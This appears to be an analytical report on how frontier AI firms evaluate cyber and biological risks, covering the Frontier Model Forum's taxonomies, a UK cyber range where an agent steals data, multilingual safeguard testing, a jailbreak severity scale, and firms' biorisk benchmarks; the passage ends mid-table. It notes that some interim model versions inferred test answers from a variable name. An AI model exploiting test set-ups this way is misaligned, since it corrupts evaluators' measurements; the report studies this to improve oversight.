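The Last Ones is a cyber range from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It simulates an attack on a company network in which the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses results from the range, the attack has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, and the score depends on how many milestones the agent reaches.

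The method is clearly a cyber range exercise. The skills take more work, because different parts of the attack belong to different ones.

| Part of the attack | Skill in the Forum's taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Exploiting flaws | Vulnerability discovery and exploitation |
| Stealing credentials | Probably network operations |
| Moving between machines | Network operations |
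| Reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does) | Vulnerability discovery and exploitation |
| Establishing further access | Network operations |
| Working with the supplied hacking software | Tool usage |

One test therefore covers four of the six skills. It would also cover malicious code generation if the agent wrote its own code to extract the data, but none of the listed parts involves deceiving a person. Because the agent works alone, the result is mainly evidence of whether a model could carry out an attack by itself, and much weaker evidence of how much it would help a beginner. As in biology, the test's objective depends on how it is run.

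The skills a model demonstrates depend on how far it gets. An agent that gets stuck at the fourth milestone provides no evidence about the remaining five. Two firms could both report running The Last Ones even though one had tested four skills and the other only two.

Unlike separate puzzles, a range also shows how much small gains in reliability matter over a long attack. Suppose an agent has a 95 percent chance of completing each of the 32 steps, that the steps are independent, and that it gets one try at each. Its chance of finishing the whole attack is 0.95³², or about 19 percent. With 99 percent reliability at each step, the chance rises to about 72 percent. A CTF score that moved from 95 to 99 percent would look like a minor improvement on a nearly saturated test. The calculation is simplified, since real agents can retry and some steps are harder than others.

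The set-up in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gives each model five runs and up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). With only five runs, a model that can finish the attack one time in five would fail every run about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A firm that allowed fewer tokens or runs might get a lower score from the same model on the same range.

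Ranges can presumably saturate too, although the Forum mentions saturation only for benchmarks. Meserole told the House subcommittee in June 2026 that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex range from the same institute.

### Comparing coverage with biology

Both taxonomies classify evaluations by method and domain, but they distinguish what a model knows from what it can do in different ways. The biology taxonomy makes this distinction by domain, with "hazardous biological knowledge" and "automated processes" as separate domains, and it has no methods specifically for agents. The cyber taxonomy makes it mostly by method, using knowledge benchmarks to test what a model knows and CTF exercises, ranges and capability benchmarks to test what an agent can do.

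The cyber taxonomy also has no domain for general programming ability, which would be the natural equivalent of biology's domains of scientific knowledge and scientific reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum treats SWE-bench Verified as a cyber benchmark, but fixing ordinary bugs doesn't belong to any of the six skills. A firm that reports SWE-bench Verified therefore fills no cell in the cyber taxonomy, although reporting a general biology benchmark such as LAB-Bench would fill one in the biological taxonomy.

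This makes it misleading to compare how much of each taxonomy a firm covers. Seven methods and six skills give 42 cyber cells, against 27 in the finer biological count. A firm whose tests filled 12 cells in each field would cover 44 percent of biology and 29 percent of cyber. If the three kinds of benchmark counted as one method, cyber would have 30 cells and the firm would cover 40 percent of them. Ranges can raise a firm's cyber coverage, because a single range can fill four cells at once, whereas a biological benchmark might fill only one.

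Four plainer questions allow a fairer comparison.

| Question | Biological taxonomy | Cyber taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model know? | Scientific knowledge and hazardous knowledge (domains) | Knowledge benchmark (method) |
| What can it do by itself? | Automated processes (domain) | CTF exercise, range or capability benchmark (methods) |
| How much does it help people? | Controlled trial (method) | Controlled trial (method) |
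| Do the safeguards work? | Safeguard evaluation, in any of three senses | Safeguard evaluation (method) |

The four questions leave out a lot of detail, and red-team exercises could help answer any of them. But a firm that answers all four for biology and only two for cyber probably has a gap in its cyber testing or in what it publishes about that testing, whereas a 15-percentage-point difference in filled cells might come entirely from the Forum's choice of categories.

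### How much evidence a threshold decision needs

The members word their cyber thresholds differently, but most concern either a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or one that can carry out a whole attack without human help.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks a single test is unlikely to settle either question. It says firms should base the decision on evidence from several evaluations and other sources, interpreted as a whole. It also admits that it is "unclear which precise combination of evidence is needed".

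The combination of tests matters as well as their number. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has crossed a threshold, which is odds of 1 to 9. The model then does well in a CTF exercise, a result three times as likely if it has crossed the threshold as if it hasn't. That triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. The model also does well in a range, a result four times as likely if it has crossed the threshold. If the two tests are independent, this quadruples the odds to 12 to 9, and the probability rises to 57 percent. But if the range contained much the same puzzles as the CTF exercise, the second result would leave the probability near 25 percent. Nobody has reliable values for these multipliers, and the Forum lists as an open question how performance on assessments translates into risk.

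The taxonomy names five abilities that could be strong indicators: helping to plan an attack, finding a flaw that the software's makers don't know about (a zero-day), developing complex malware, gaining greater privileges within a system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. The model should be significantly better at these than other available resources. Social engineering and tool usage, two of the six skills, aren't listed separately, though an attack on a well-defended target might involve both.

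The Forum refers readers to its appendix for ways to test the five abilities. The appendix lists published evaluations by author and method but doesn't match any of them to an ability. The Forum's 2025 brief on biological thresholds at least matched methods to abilities.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed a more structured way to combine cyber tests. It adapts the safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, to offensive cyber capabilities. A developer would start with the claim that its model doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk and break that claim into narrower ones. It would identify ways the model could cause harm, choose tasks to represent them, decide how to run the tests and connect the results back to the original claim. A missing test would then leave a claim visibly unsupported. The Forum asks for a holistic assessment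 but doesn't prescribe a structure like this, so two firms could follow its advice with very different sets of tests.

### Whether each firm needs every test

If no one knows which combination of tests is enough, the cautious choice for a firm is to run every test. It can't easily fill gaps with a competitor's scores, because those describe a different model. The principle of cumulative evidence therefore seems to give each firm a reason to run the full set rather than a share of it.

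I think — no single reading of the Forum's advice settles this, but parts of it cut the other way.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that firms use training compute to pick out the models worth examining, then compare those with a reference model on benchmarks, rather than fully test every model. In April 2025 it said that such comparisons take days and are often enough for models below the frontier. Closer testing of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks. If a firm releases ten models in a year and only two come near a threshold, it needs to fully test only those two.

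Firms can sometimes shorten the list too, because a bottleneck assessment of one crucial ability may be enough to rule out a threat. The Frontier Model Forum warns that experts could choose the wrong ability, and that an attacker could combine models with different strengths, using one to get past an obstacle that would stop another. If those models came from different firms, no firm that tested only its own would notice the danger. Firms therefore have a reason to exchange results, even though one firm's score can't replace another's.

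More importantly, even a firm that has to run every test can use tests built by others. If cumulative evidence meant that the six firms in the earlier example needed eight tests instead of four, sharing the work of building them would save 400 units instead of 200. So the principle makes it harder for a firm to skip a test because a competitor has run it, at least for its most capable models, but it strengthens the case for dividing up the design of tests.

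Developers can also avoid some of the duplication by using outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum points out that specialised security firms have tested several developers' models and can help developers that lack the expertise. Six developers could hire the same assessor and benefit from one set of tests without dealing with each other.

### Common benchmarks with no named builder

At the end of the report, the Frontier Model Forum calls collaboration essential for developing "standardized cyber evaluation frameworks, shared red-teaming methodologies, and common benchmarks". This is a more direct request for shared tests than anything in the 2024 briefs. But the Forum doesn't say whether a firm, an institute or the Forum itself would build them, and it sets no date. It invites researchers and organisations to get in touch if they want to help harmonise the frameworks.

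The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* includes protocols for assessing cyber capabilities and "robust testing frameworks" among the aims of the Forum's cyber working group. In late August 2026, the only publication it listed was the February report.

Meserole was no more specific in June. He asked for harder benchmarks, tests based on realistic threats and a wider variety of methods. He credited the Forum and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among others, with important investments in cyber testing, but didn't propose that any of them build a common test for the six firms.

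The US government may develop a common set of tests before the firms do. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*. The agencies would use it to decide which models have cyber capabilities high enough to count as "covered frontier models". If they ran the same tests on every developer's models, the results would be easier to compare than scores from six sets of in-house tools. Classification would also help keep the answers out of training data, but it would make it very hard for outsiders to check whether the firms had stopped building similar tests of their own.

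## The Forum's 2026 guidance on multilingual tests and its rating scale for jailbreaks

Two of the Forum's later documents do more than name types of test. A brief of 7 July 2026 advises on testing models in languages other than English. In November the Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Neither document assigns work to a firm, but common methods or a common scale could help one firm use what another has produced.

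### Why translating an English test isn't enough

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Public tests for these threats are mostly in English. Most multilingual safety benchmarks on other subjects cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A model's safeguards may be weaker in languages its developer has hardly tested. English-only tests can also make a model look less capable than it is, because some technical knowledge is easier to find in other languages.

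Neither of the Forum's taxonomies has a dimension for language. Testing in ten languages would expand the biosecurity taxonomy from 27 cells to 270.

The Frontier Model Forum advises firms not to rely on machine translation alone when adapting an English benchmark, although this is the cheapest option. Translation can change a question's meaning, and a translated set will miss dangers that have no English equivalent. If a model has already trained on the English answers, the translated test may be contaminated too. The risk an answer poses also depends on the country, since one that would be fairly harmless elsewhere could be a real help to an attacker where controls on biological materials are weak.

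The Forum also wants firms to measure uplift separately in each language, compared with what a person could find with a web search in that language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35 percent of people succeed at a task with a model in either of two languages. Without the model, 25 percent succeed in the first language and 10 percent in the second, which has less information online. The uplift is then 10 percentage points in the first language and 25 in the second.

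Because nobody can test every language fully, the Forum suggests three tiers: full coverage for a few priority languages, basic coverage for some others, and a minimum safety standard for languages with little available text. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than ordinary tests, since an attacker can choose any language.

Grading is harder too. The Frontier Model Forum cites a joint exercise in which government institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated graders disagreed materially with human experts in several of the languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The Forum therefore recommends checking an automated grader in each language before relying on it, and reporting results by language. An overall average can hide a weakness in one language, since a model that refused 98 percent of harmful requests in nine languages and 60 percent in a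 tenth would still average 94 percent.

The exercise didn't settle where such failures come from. The model may behave worse in another language, or the classifiers around it (AI systems that detect and block dangerous use) may miss more. The Forum wants firms to test the model and the finished product separately so they know which to fix.

### Nobody has divided the languages

The brief is meant to describe emerging industry practice, but most of it is advice about what firms should do. Its few statements about current practice are general, for example that developers rarely do safety training outside English and increasingly keep their CBRN and cyber tests private. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't attribute any practice to a particular member or say how many firms follow it, so readers can't tell from the brief how much the six firms differ, or whether any of them tests for biological dangers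 in Hindi, for example.

The Forum doesn't propose that firms share translations or test sets, or divide the languages among themselves. This is a bit surprising, because languages would be easy to divide and the savings could be large. In the earlier example, six firms wanted the same four tests, and building them once saved 200 units. If adapting a test to another language cost 5 units, and every firm adapted all four tests to ten languages, the total would be 6 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 1,200 units. Sharing the adaptations would cut that to 200, saving another 1,000.

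Few people have both the native fluency and the expertise in the danger itself that test writers and graders need. Export-control law may restrict who can see the questions, and each additional translator or annotation platform raises the risk of a leak. But a firm working alone faces the same obstacles, and six separate teams would expose similar material to more people than one team would, so the leak risk may be an argument for sharing if the firms trust one another's security.

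The Frontier Model Forum expects "a growing need for shared multilingual evaluation infrastructure" with controlled access. It thinks government AI safety institutes are well placed to bring experts together and host sensitive tests. This is more specific than its February call for common cyber benchmarks, in which it did not say who should build them.

Governments have already tried the basic method. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, experts from a network led by Singapore and Japan translated or checked questions from three existing benchmarks in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Malay. The questions concerned risks such as privacy, crime and intellectual property, so covering biological weapons would require many new ones. If institutes wrote those questions, the firms would be using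 outside help rather than dividing the work among themselves.

The language-specific baselines may be the best candidate for sharing because, like any human baseline, they don't depend on the model. The Forum lists them as future work but doesn't say who should produce them.

### Four scores for a jailbreak

The other document is Version 1.0 of the Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats, which Kumari covered in *Explained* for the Indian newspaper Business Standard on 9 November 2026. The framework applies to jailbreaks that have already succeeded and unlock help with cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum wants organisations to address more dangerous jailbreaks before minor ones.

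An assessor gives a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the lowest and highest levels of each.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do nothing that existing tools don't already allow | The model is about as useful for attacks as it would be without safeguards |
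| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target only | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Adding the two groups gives a final rating between low and critical, but capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling on that rating. There is a ceiling because a jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can already do the same thing by other means. For example, criminals already sell attacks that flood a website with traffic to knock it offline, so a jailbreak that produces an equally good attack gets a zero for gain, however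 easy it is to use. The platform's ordinary security measures should still deal with it.

A hypothetical jailbreak lets a model find software flaws that other available tools miss, though less well than the same model could without safeguards, so it scores 2 for gain. It scores 1 for scope because it works on several programs but only for this one task. It scores 2 for deployment because someone with moderate experience can use it, and 1 for discovery because finding it took a specialist several weeks.

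severity = 2 + 1 = 3

likelihood = 2 + 1 = 3

total = 3 + 3 = 6 out of 12

Turning the total into a rating requires cut-offs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 0 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 medium, 7 to 9 high and 10 to 12 critical. This jailbreak then rates medium. A second one scores 0 for gain, 2 for scope, 3 for deployment and 3 for discovery, for a total of 8. By addition alone, it would rate high and rank ahead of the first. The ceiling prevents that because the second jailbreak gives attackers nothing new.

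The floor keeps a rating from being too low. A jailbreak that scores 3 for gain and 0 for everything else totals only 3, but it would be odd to rate it low if it let users do something no other tool could.

### A scale that moves with the available tools

In July 2026 Anthropic had published a draft scale with four scores very similar to the Forum's. The draft uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to illustrate how capability gain changes over time. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored well above zero. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

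The Forum's baseline changes in the same way, according to Tom's Hardware. Two firms that rate the same jailbreak a year apart could therefore give it different scores without either making a mistake. A rating needs to include its date and, ideally, a list of the tools the assessor compared the model with.

Several firms most likely developed the jailbreak scale together, starting from or alongside Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware called that draft and the Forum's version strikingly similar but had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners were helping to write Anthropic's draft, and that they modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. In the Forum's announcement, executives from Amazon and Google DeepMind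 say that their firms contributed to the November version.

The rating scale is harder to credit to the February taxonomy. Anthropic published its draft of the scale when it restored access to its model Claude Fable 5 after a brief suspension, which Resilient Cyber attributes to export controls. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to be able to discuss the risk from a jailbreak in consistent terms, which was a pressing reason to build a scale whether or not the Forum had classified cyber tests.

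### Using another firm's finding

A firm learns very little about a competitor's findings from a list of test types. If Firm A says it ran a safeguard evaluation, Firm B learns what kind of work A did but not whether B's own models are at risk. If A reports a jailbreak rated 3 for gain, 2 for scope, 3 for deployment and 2 for discovery, B has a reason to look at it today. A firm that received 40 such reports and had time to examine 10 could start with the highest ratings. The Forum's members could use the scale under their existing agreement to exchange vulnerability reports.

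Firm B couldn't copy all four of Firm A's scores. Capability gain, like a test score, is specific to one model, and the jailbreak might not work on B's model at all. Scope could differ for the same reasons. Ease of discovery should carry over better, because a method that anyone can look up is public whichever model it targets. Deployment probably falls between these. B would still have to try the jailbreak on its own model, but A would already have found it, which may have taken a specialist weeks.

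This would be a modest division of labour, since one firm would use another's output instead of repeating the search. But the scale doesn't divide the search itself, because no firm has to look for jailbreaks in a particular area. A firm that reports none may have good safeguards or may hardly have looked. The scale also covers only cyber threats, so it can't rank a jailbreak that gives access to biological knowledge.

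### Whether assessors agree

The scale depends on different assessors giving similar scores. In the invented case, an assessor who gave 3 for gain instead of 2 would raise the total to 7 and the rating from medium to high. Tom's Hardware reports that many AI companies already have their own rating systems, and staff used to those may interpret the new definitions differently.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to try the scale on a range of jailbreaks to see whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It hasn't said how many assessors will take part or how much agreement would be enough.

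Simple percentages can flatter a scale, because assessors who give most jailbreaks the same rating will often agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors rate 50 jailbreaks and agree on 35, or 70 percent. Each rates 20 percent of them low, 60 percent medium, 10 percent high and 10 percent critical. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 42 percent. Kappa, the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved, is therefore (0.70 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42), or about 0.48. A firm might accept that for deciding what to examine first, but probably not for deciding that it could ignore a report.

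Assessors can also agree on a wrong rating, for example if they all underrate jailbreaks that take some skill to use. The Forum also intends to check whether the ratings reflect meaningful differences in risk. That will be harder than checking agreement, since there are presumably few real attacks to compare the ratings with.

The scale is still provisional. The Frontier Model Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and will consult its members on them before publishing an updated version. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

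### Meta's position

In its announcement, the Frontier Model Forum quotes executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, who all welcome the scale. It quotes nobody from Meta, and Meta's membership alone doesn't show that it supports every document the Forum publishes. Anthropic's executive thanks security experts "across member companies" without naming the companies.

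Executives from five of the six members publicly supported the scale, but none promised that their firm would publish ratings on it or use it to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Meta, the sixth member, doesn't appear to have supported or opposed the scale in public. The lack of a quotation from Meta could reflect disagreement, or its press office may just not have approved a statement in time.

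## Which biological tests the member firms report

The Forum's biological brief of December 2024 ends with a list of 18 papers, posts and system cards that report tests. The list gives a rough picture of the testing members had done before the taxonomy existed. Twelve entries involve benchmarks, six involve red-team exercises and six involve controlled studies (six entries combine two methods). Nine of the 18 come from member firms.

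| Firm | Documents listed | With benchmarks | With red-teaming | With controlled studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Forum's list is weak evidence that the firms specialised, even though it includes only controlled studies for Meta and no controlled studies for Google. The Forum calls the list non-exhaustive, so a zero means only that it listed no public document of that kind. Each entry is a whole document, so a system card with ten tests counts the same as a card with one. The Forum also recorded methods but not domains, so if two firms each have a benchmark, one might have tested textbook biology and the other weapons production.

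### Benchmarks in three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out between April and June 2025. They picked these three partly because the reports were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or had written too little about their chemical and biological tests. The comparison does not cover Amazon, Meta or Microsoft.

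Reed and colleagues name each benchmark and its builder but don't use the Forum's domains. The domains in this table are therefore interpretations, some based on little more than a test's name.

| Benchmark | Builder | Likely domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | Hazardous knowledge | Pick one answer | Pick all correct answers | Pick one answer |
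| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse | Scientific reasoning | One part, rewritten | Four parts | Three parts |
| WMDP | Outside researchers | Hazardous knowledge | – | – | Yes |
| Long-form Biorisk Questions | Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI | Hazardous knowledge | Yes | – | – |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI | Hazardous knowledge | Yes | – | – |
| Long-form Virology Tasks | SecureBio | Hazardous knowledge or automated processes | – | Yes | – |
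| Bioweapons Knowledge Questions | Deloitte | Hazardous knowledge | – | Yes | – |
| Creative Biology | SecureBio | Scientific reasoning | – | Yes | – |
| Short-horizon computational biology tasks | Faculty.ai and Anthropic | Automated processes | – | Yes | – |

If the long-form virology tasks count as hazardous knowledge, the number of benchmarks per cell is as follows.

| Benchmarks of | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
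|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scientific reasoning | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hazardous biological knowledge | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated processes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The firms also used other methods. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covered expert red-teaming, a test of whether the model could get DNA orders past screening, and trials of how much it helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. Reed and colleagues left out trials and red-teaming, so their comparison covers only the benchmark row of the Forum's taxonomy.

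None of the nine benchmarks mainly tests general scientific knowledge. The three firms could all have overlooked this category, but it's more likely that they had little to learn from asking frontier models textbook questions.

### The overlap by name and by cell

OpenAI and Anthropic used eight of these benchmarks between them and shared two, an overlap of 0.25 by name. Their overlap by cell was 0.67, because both tested scientific reasoning and hazardous knowledge but only Anthropic tested automated processes. OpenAI and Google shared two of five benchmarks, an overlap of 0.40, and tested in the same two cells, an overlap of 1.

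OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests of hazardous knowledge, much like the made-up firms with their private exploit tests. OpenAI had two built with Gryphon Scientific, while Anthropic used one from Deloitte and another from SecureBio. In spring 2025 all three firms did use two of the same benchmarks, but both came from non-profit research organisations, and no firm used a benchmark that another member had built.

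Even 0.25 is a generous estimate, because it counts tests with different answer formats as the same test. In the virology test, OpenAI's model had to choose one correct answer, while Anthropic's had to find every correct answer and no wrong ones, which is much harder. OpenAI also changed ProtocolQA, the only part of LAB-Bench it used, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. If tests with different formats are counted separately, OpenAI and Anthropic had no tests in common, and the overlap between OpenAI and Google falls to 1/6, or 0.17.

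Two tests of hazardous knowledge could fall in the same cell yet cover different steps in creating a threat. Anthropic said only that its Deloitte questions tested knowledge of biological weapons and of specific steps in making them. It did not say which steps, so nobody outside the firm can tell how much of OpenAI's work the questions repeated.

### What the reports leave out

Reed and colleagues measured the reports against the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It lists what a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological benchmark, including the threat the test relates to, the number and type of questions, how graders scored the answers, how testers got the best performance from the model, the margin of error, and how well people do on the same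 test. The checklist rates only the reporting, so a firm could score well by fully describing a bad test.

The Forum's work had some influence on McCaslin and colleagues, who refer readers to its biological taxonomy for evaluation methods. They also cite the Forum's thresholds brief to explain why they started with chemistry and biology, where there seemed to be more agreement than in most other areas.

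At least one of the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full, but no account of a single test came close. OpenAI's account of its ProtocolQA test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and its account of its long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues found no sample question in any of the reports, no full description of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and no statement of what result would have changed the firm's conclusion. They sent their ratings to the firms' safety teams for comment before finalising them, though some ratings still required judgement.

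These omissions limit comparisons between firms. Anthropic's set from Deloitte has 33 private questions, and a reader can't tell whether they require recalling facts or planning something. A test of recall clearly measures knowledge, but a test of planning might belong partly under scientific reasoning. One sample question, with the dangerous details removed, would probably show which kind of test it is.

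Scores are no easier to compare. For the virology test, Google gave a labelled margin of error but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications to Google's six results. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned out to have beaten the experts on three tests and to have plausibly matched them on the rest. A reader of Google's report alone would have learned only that the model was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. (The human virology score came from the harder answer format, so that comparison flatters the model.)

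Where details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which would vouch for them in the report. That might reassure the public, but it wouldn't give a competitor enough detail to reuse the test.

### OpenAI's tests in September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a fuller record of the firm's current tests and divides them by threshold. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human help.

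| Test | Source | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | | | |
| Virology troubleshooting | SecureBio | 31% | 55.8% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | 54% | 41.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI | 80% | 63.3% |
| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI | 36.4% | 48.4% |
| **Critical** | | | |
| Packaging of a virus shell used in gene therapy | Dyno Therapeutics | 0.600 | 0.528 |
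| Effects of mutations on a human protein | Data from Velocity Bio | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | Data from an academic collaborator | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Unpublished experiment | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra passed the thresholds for virology and TroubleshootingBench outright, but passed the 80 percent threshold for tacit knowledge only after an adjustment for refusals. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound on what the model knows, which raises the tacit-knowledge score from 63.3 to 90.0 percent. On a 60-question test, those scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions from the total, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Two firms that handled refusals differently could therefore disagree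 about whether the same model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI still reports three of the High tests from its o3 report. It has dropped the long-form biorisk questions and added TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures that aren't available online and planted errors in them. It has also switched the virology test to the format in which a model must find every correct answer. Anthropic was already using that format in May 2025, so the two firms' virology testing is now more alike. OpenAI attributes the switch to SecureBio's preferred settings and doesn't mention the Forum.

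The Critical tests are harder to place in the taxonomy. In the test with the human protein, for example, the model sees about half of the laboratory measurements and predicts the rest, which is scientific reasoning. In several of the tests, the model also writes and runs its own code, which suggests automated processes. OpenAI chose all four tests as stand-ins for designing dangerous biological agents, which the Forum puts under hazardous knowledge.

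Three of the four tests are new, and all three require the model to predict unpublished experimental results. The Forum's May 2025 brief on thresholds gave this task as an example of the expert-level reasoning that firms should look for. This is the closest match between a Forum document and a member's later tests. But OpenAI had a good reason to use unpublished data anyway, because a model can't have memorised it. The Forum was also discussing help for non-experts, whereas OpenAI uses the tests to look for dangers at the expert level.

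### Anthropic's tests in 2026

Anthropic also has two biological thresholds, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, calls CB-1 (for known weapons) and CB-2 (for new ones). Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic uses some of the same tests as OpenAI. Its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 still included the Virology Capabilities Test as evidence on CB-1. For CB-2, Anthropic uses both automated tests and exercises with people, according to MCNAIR's outside review of Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1. The latest automated test that the reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026.

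Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts each worked with the model on one of two scenarios. One scenario was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

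The quoted figures compare the teams with what graders and participants guessed would have happened without the model, though the test otherwise looks like an uplift study. Expert guesses are easier to obtain than a control group but also easier to get wrong, since people who have just used a tool for two days may be poor judges of how they would have managed without it.

In their newest tests, OpenAI and Anthropic have both used bacteriophages as a safer substitute for dangerous viruses, and both have tested the design of genetic sequences. They differ more in how they judge the results. OpenAI sets a numerical threshold for each test, although it calls its newer Critical thresholds preliminary. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, and thezvi agrees but complains that it isn't clear what result would have reached that threshold. A competitor that wanted to rely on Anthropic's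 judgement would have the same problem.

### Credits, citations and dropped tests

OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated, and it is retiring two Critical tests because of flaws in their design. None of the reasons it gives for dropping biological tests is that a competitor tests for the same thing.

One of these asked the model to find the only successful protein binder among five candidates. OpenAI didn't tell the model how many would succeed, but some interim versions worked it out from a variable name containing "single_true". Astra scored 0.0 percent. Picking one at random would be right about 20 percent of the time, so Astra was presumably choosing none or several. The low score may reflect the set-up as much as the model's ability.

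The other flawed test, on DNA design, scored each design with another AI model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned that model's mistakes. OpenAI published the problem, which could help Anthropic if software also grades its RNA task. This is a small benefit to other test builders, but it isn't a division of labour.

For its biological tests, OpenAI credits SecureBio, FutureHouse, Gryphon Scientific, Dyno Therapeutics, Velocity Bio and academic researchers. In the system card, it doesn't credit another member firm with building any of these tests or cite a competitor's score as evidence about Astra.

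Anthropic relies on earlier results of its own. Part of its case that Opus 5.5 hasn't reached CB-2 is that the model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still has several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 from reaching it. Anthropic could make that comparison because it had run its own set of tests on both models. To make the same argument from a competitor's model, a firm would need the competitor's tests as well as its scores.

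The names of the tests also give no sign that the taxonomy caught on. None of the nine benchmarks from spring 2025 is named after a Forum domain. In September 2026 OpenAI sorted its tests under "wet lab capabilities", "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" and "novel design". It also divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages, the same number as in its earlier work, rather than the Forum's six steps. Both firms also write about red-teaming and uplift, terms that are older than the taxonomy.

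### A threshold that every firm checks for itself

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief helps explain why the tests are so similar. It describes four ways to set a threshold: by what a model can do, by the computing power used to train it, by the estimated probability and severity of harm, or by whether it would help someone carry out a particular scenario. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. Firms most want to know the probability of an attack, but that is very hard to estimate. As a compromise, most firms base their thresholds on capabilities.

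All six members also chose roughly the same capability, which the Forum summarised in May 2025 as giving significant help to people with limited scientific expertise.

| Firm | Whom the model might help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
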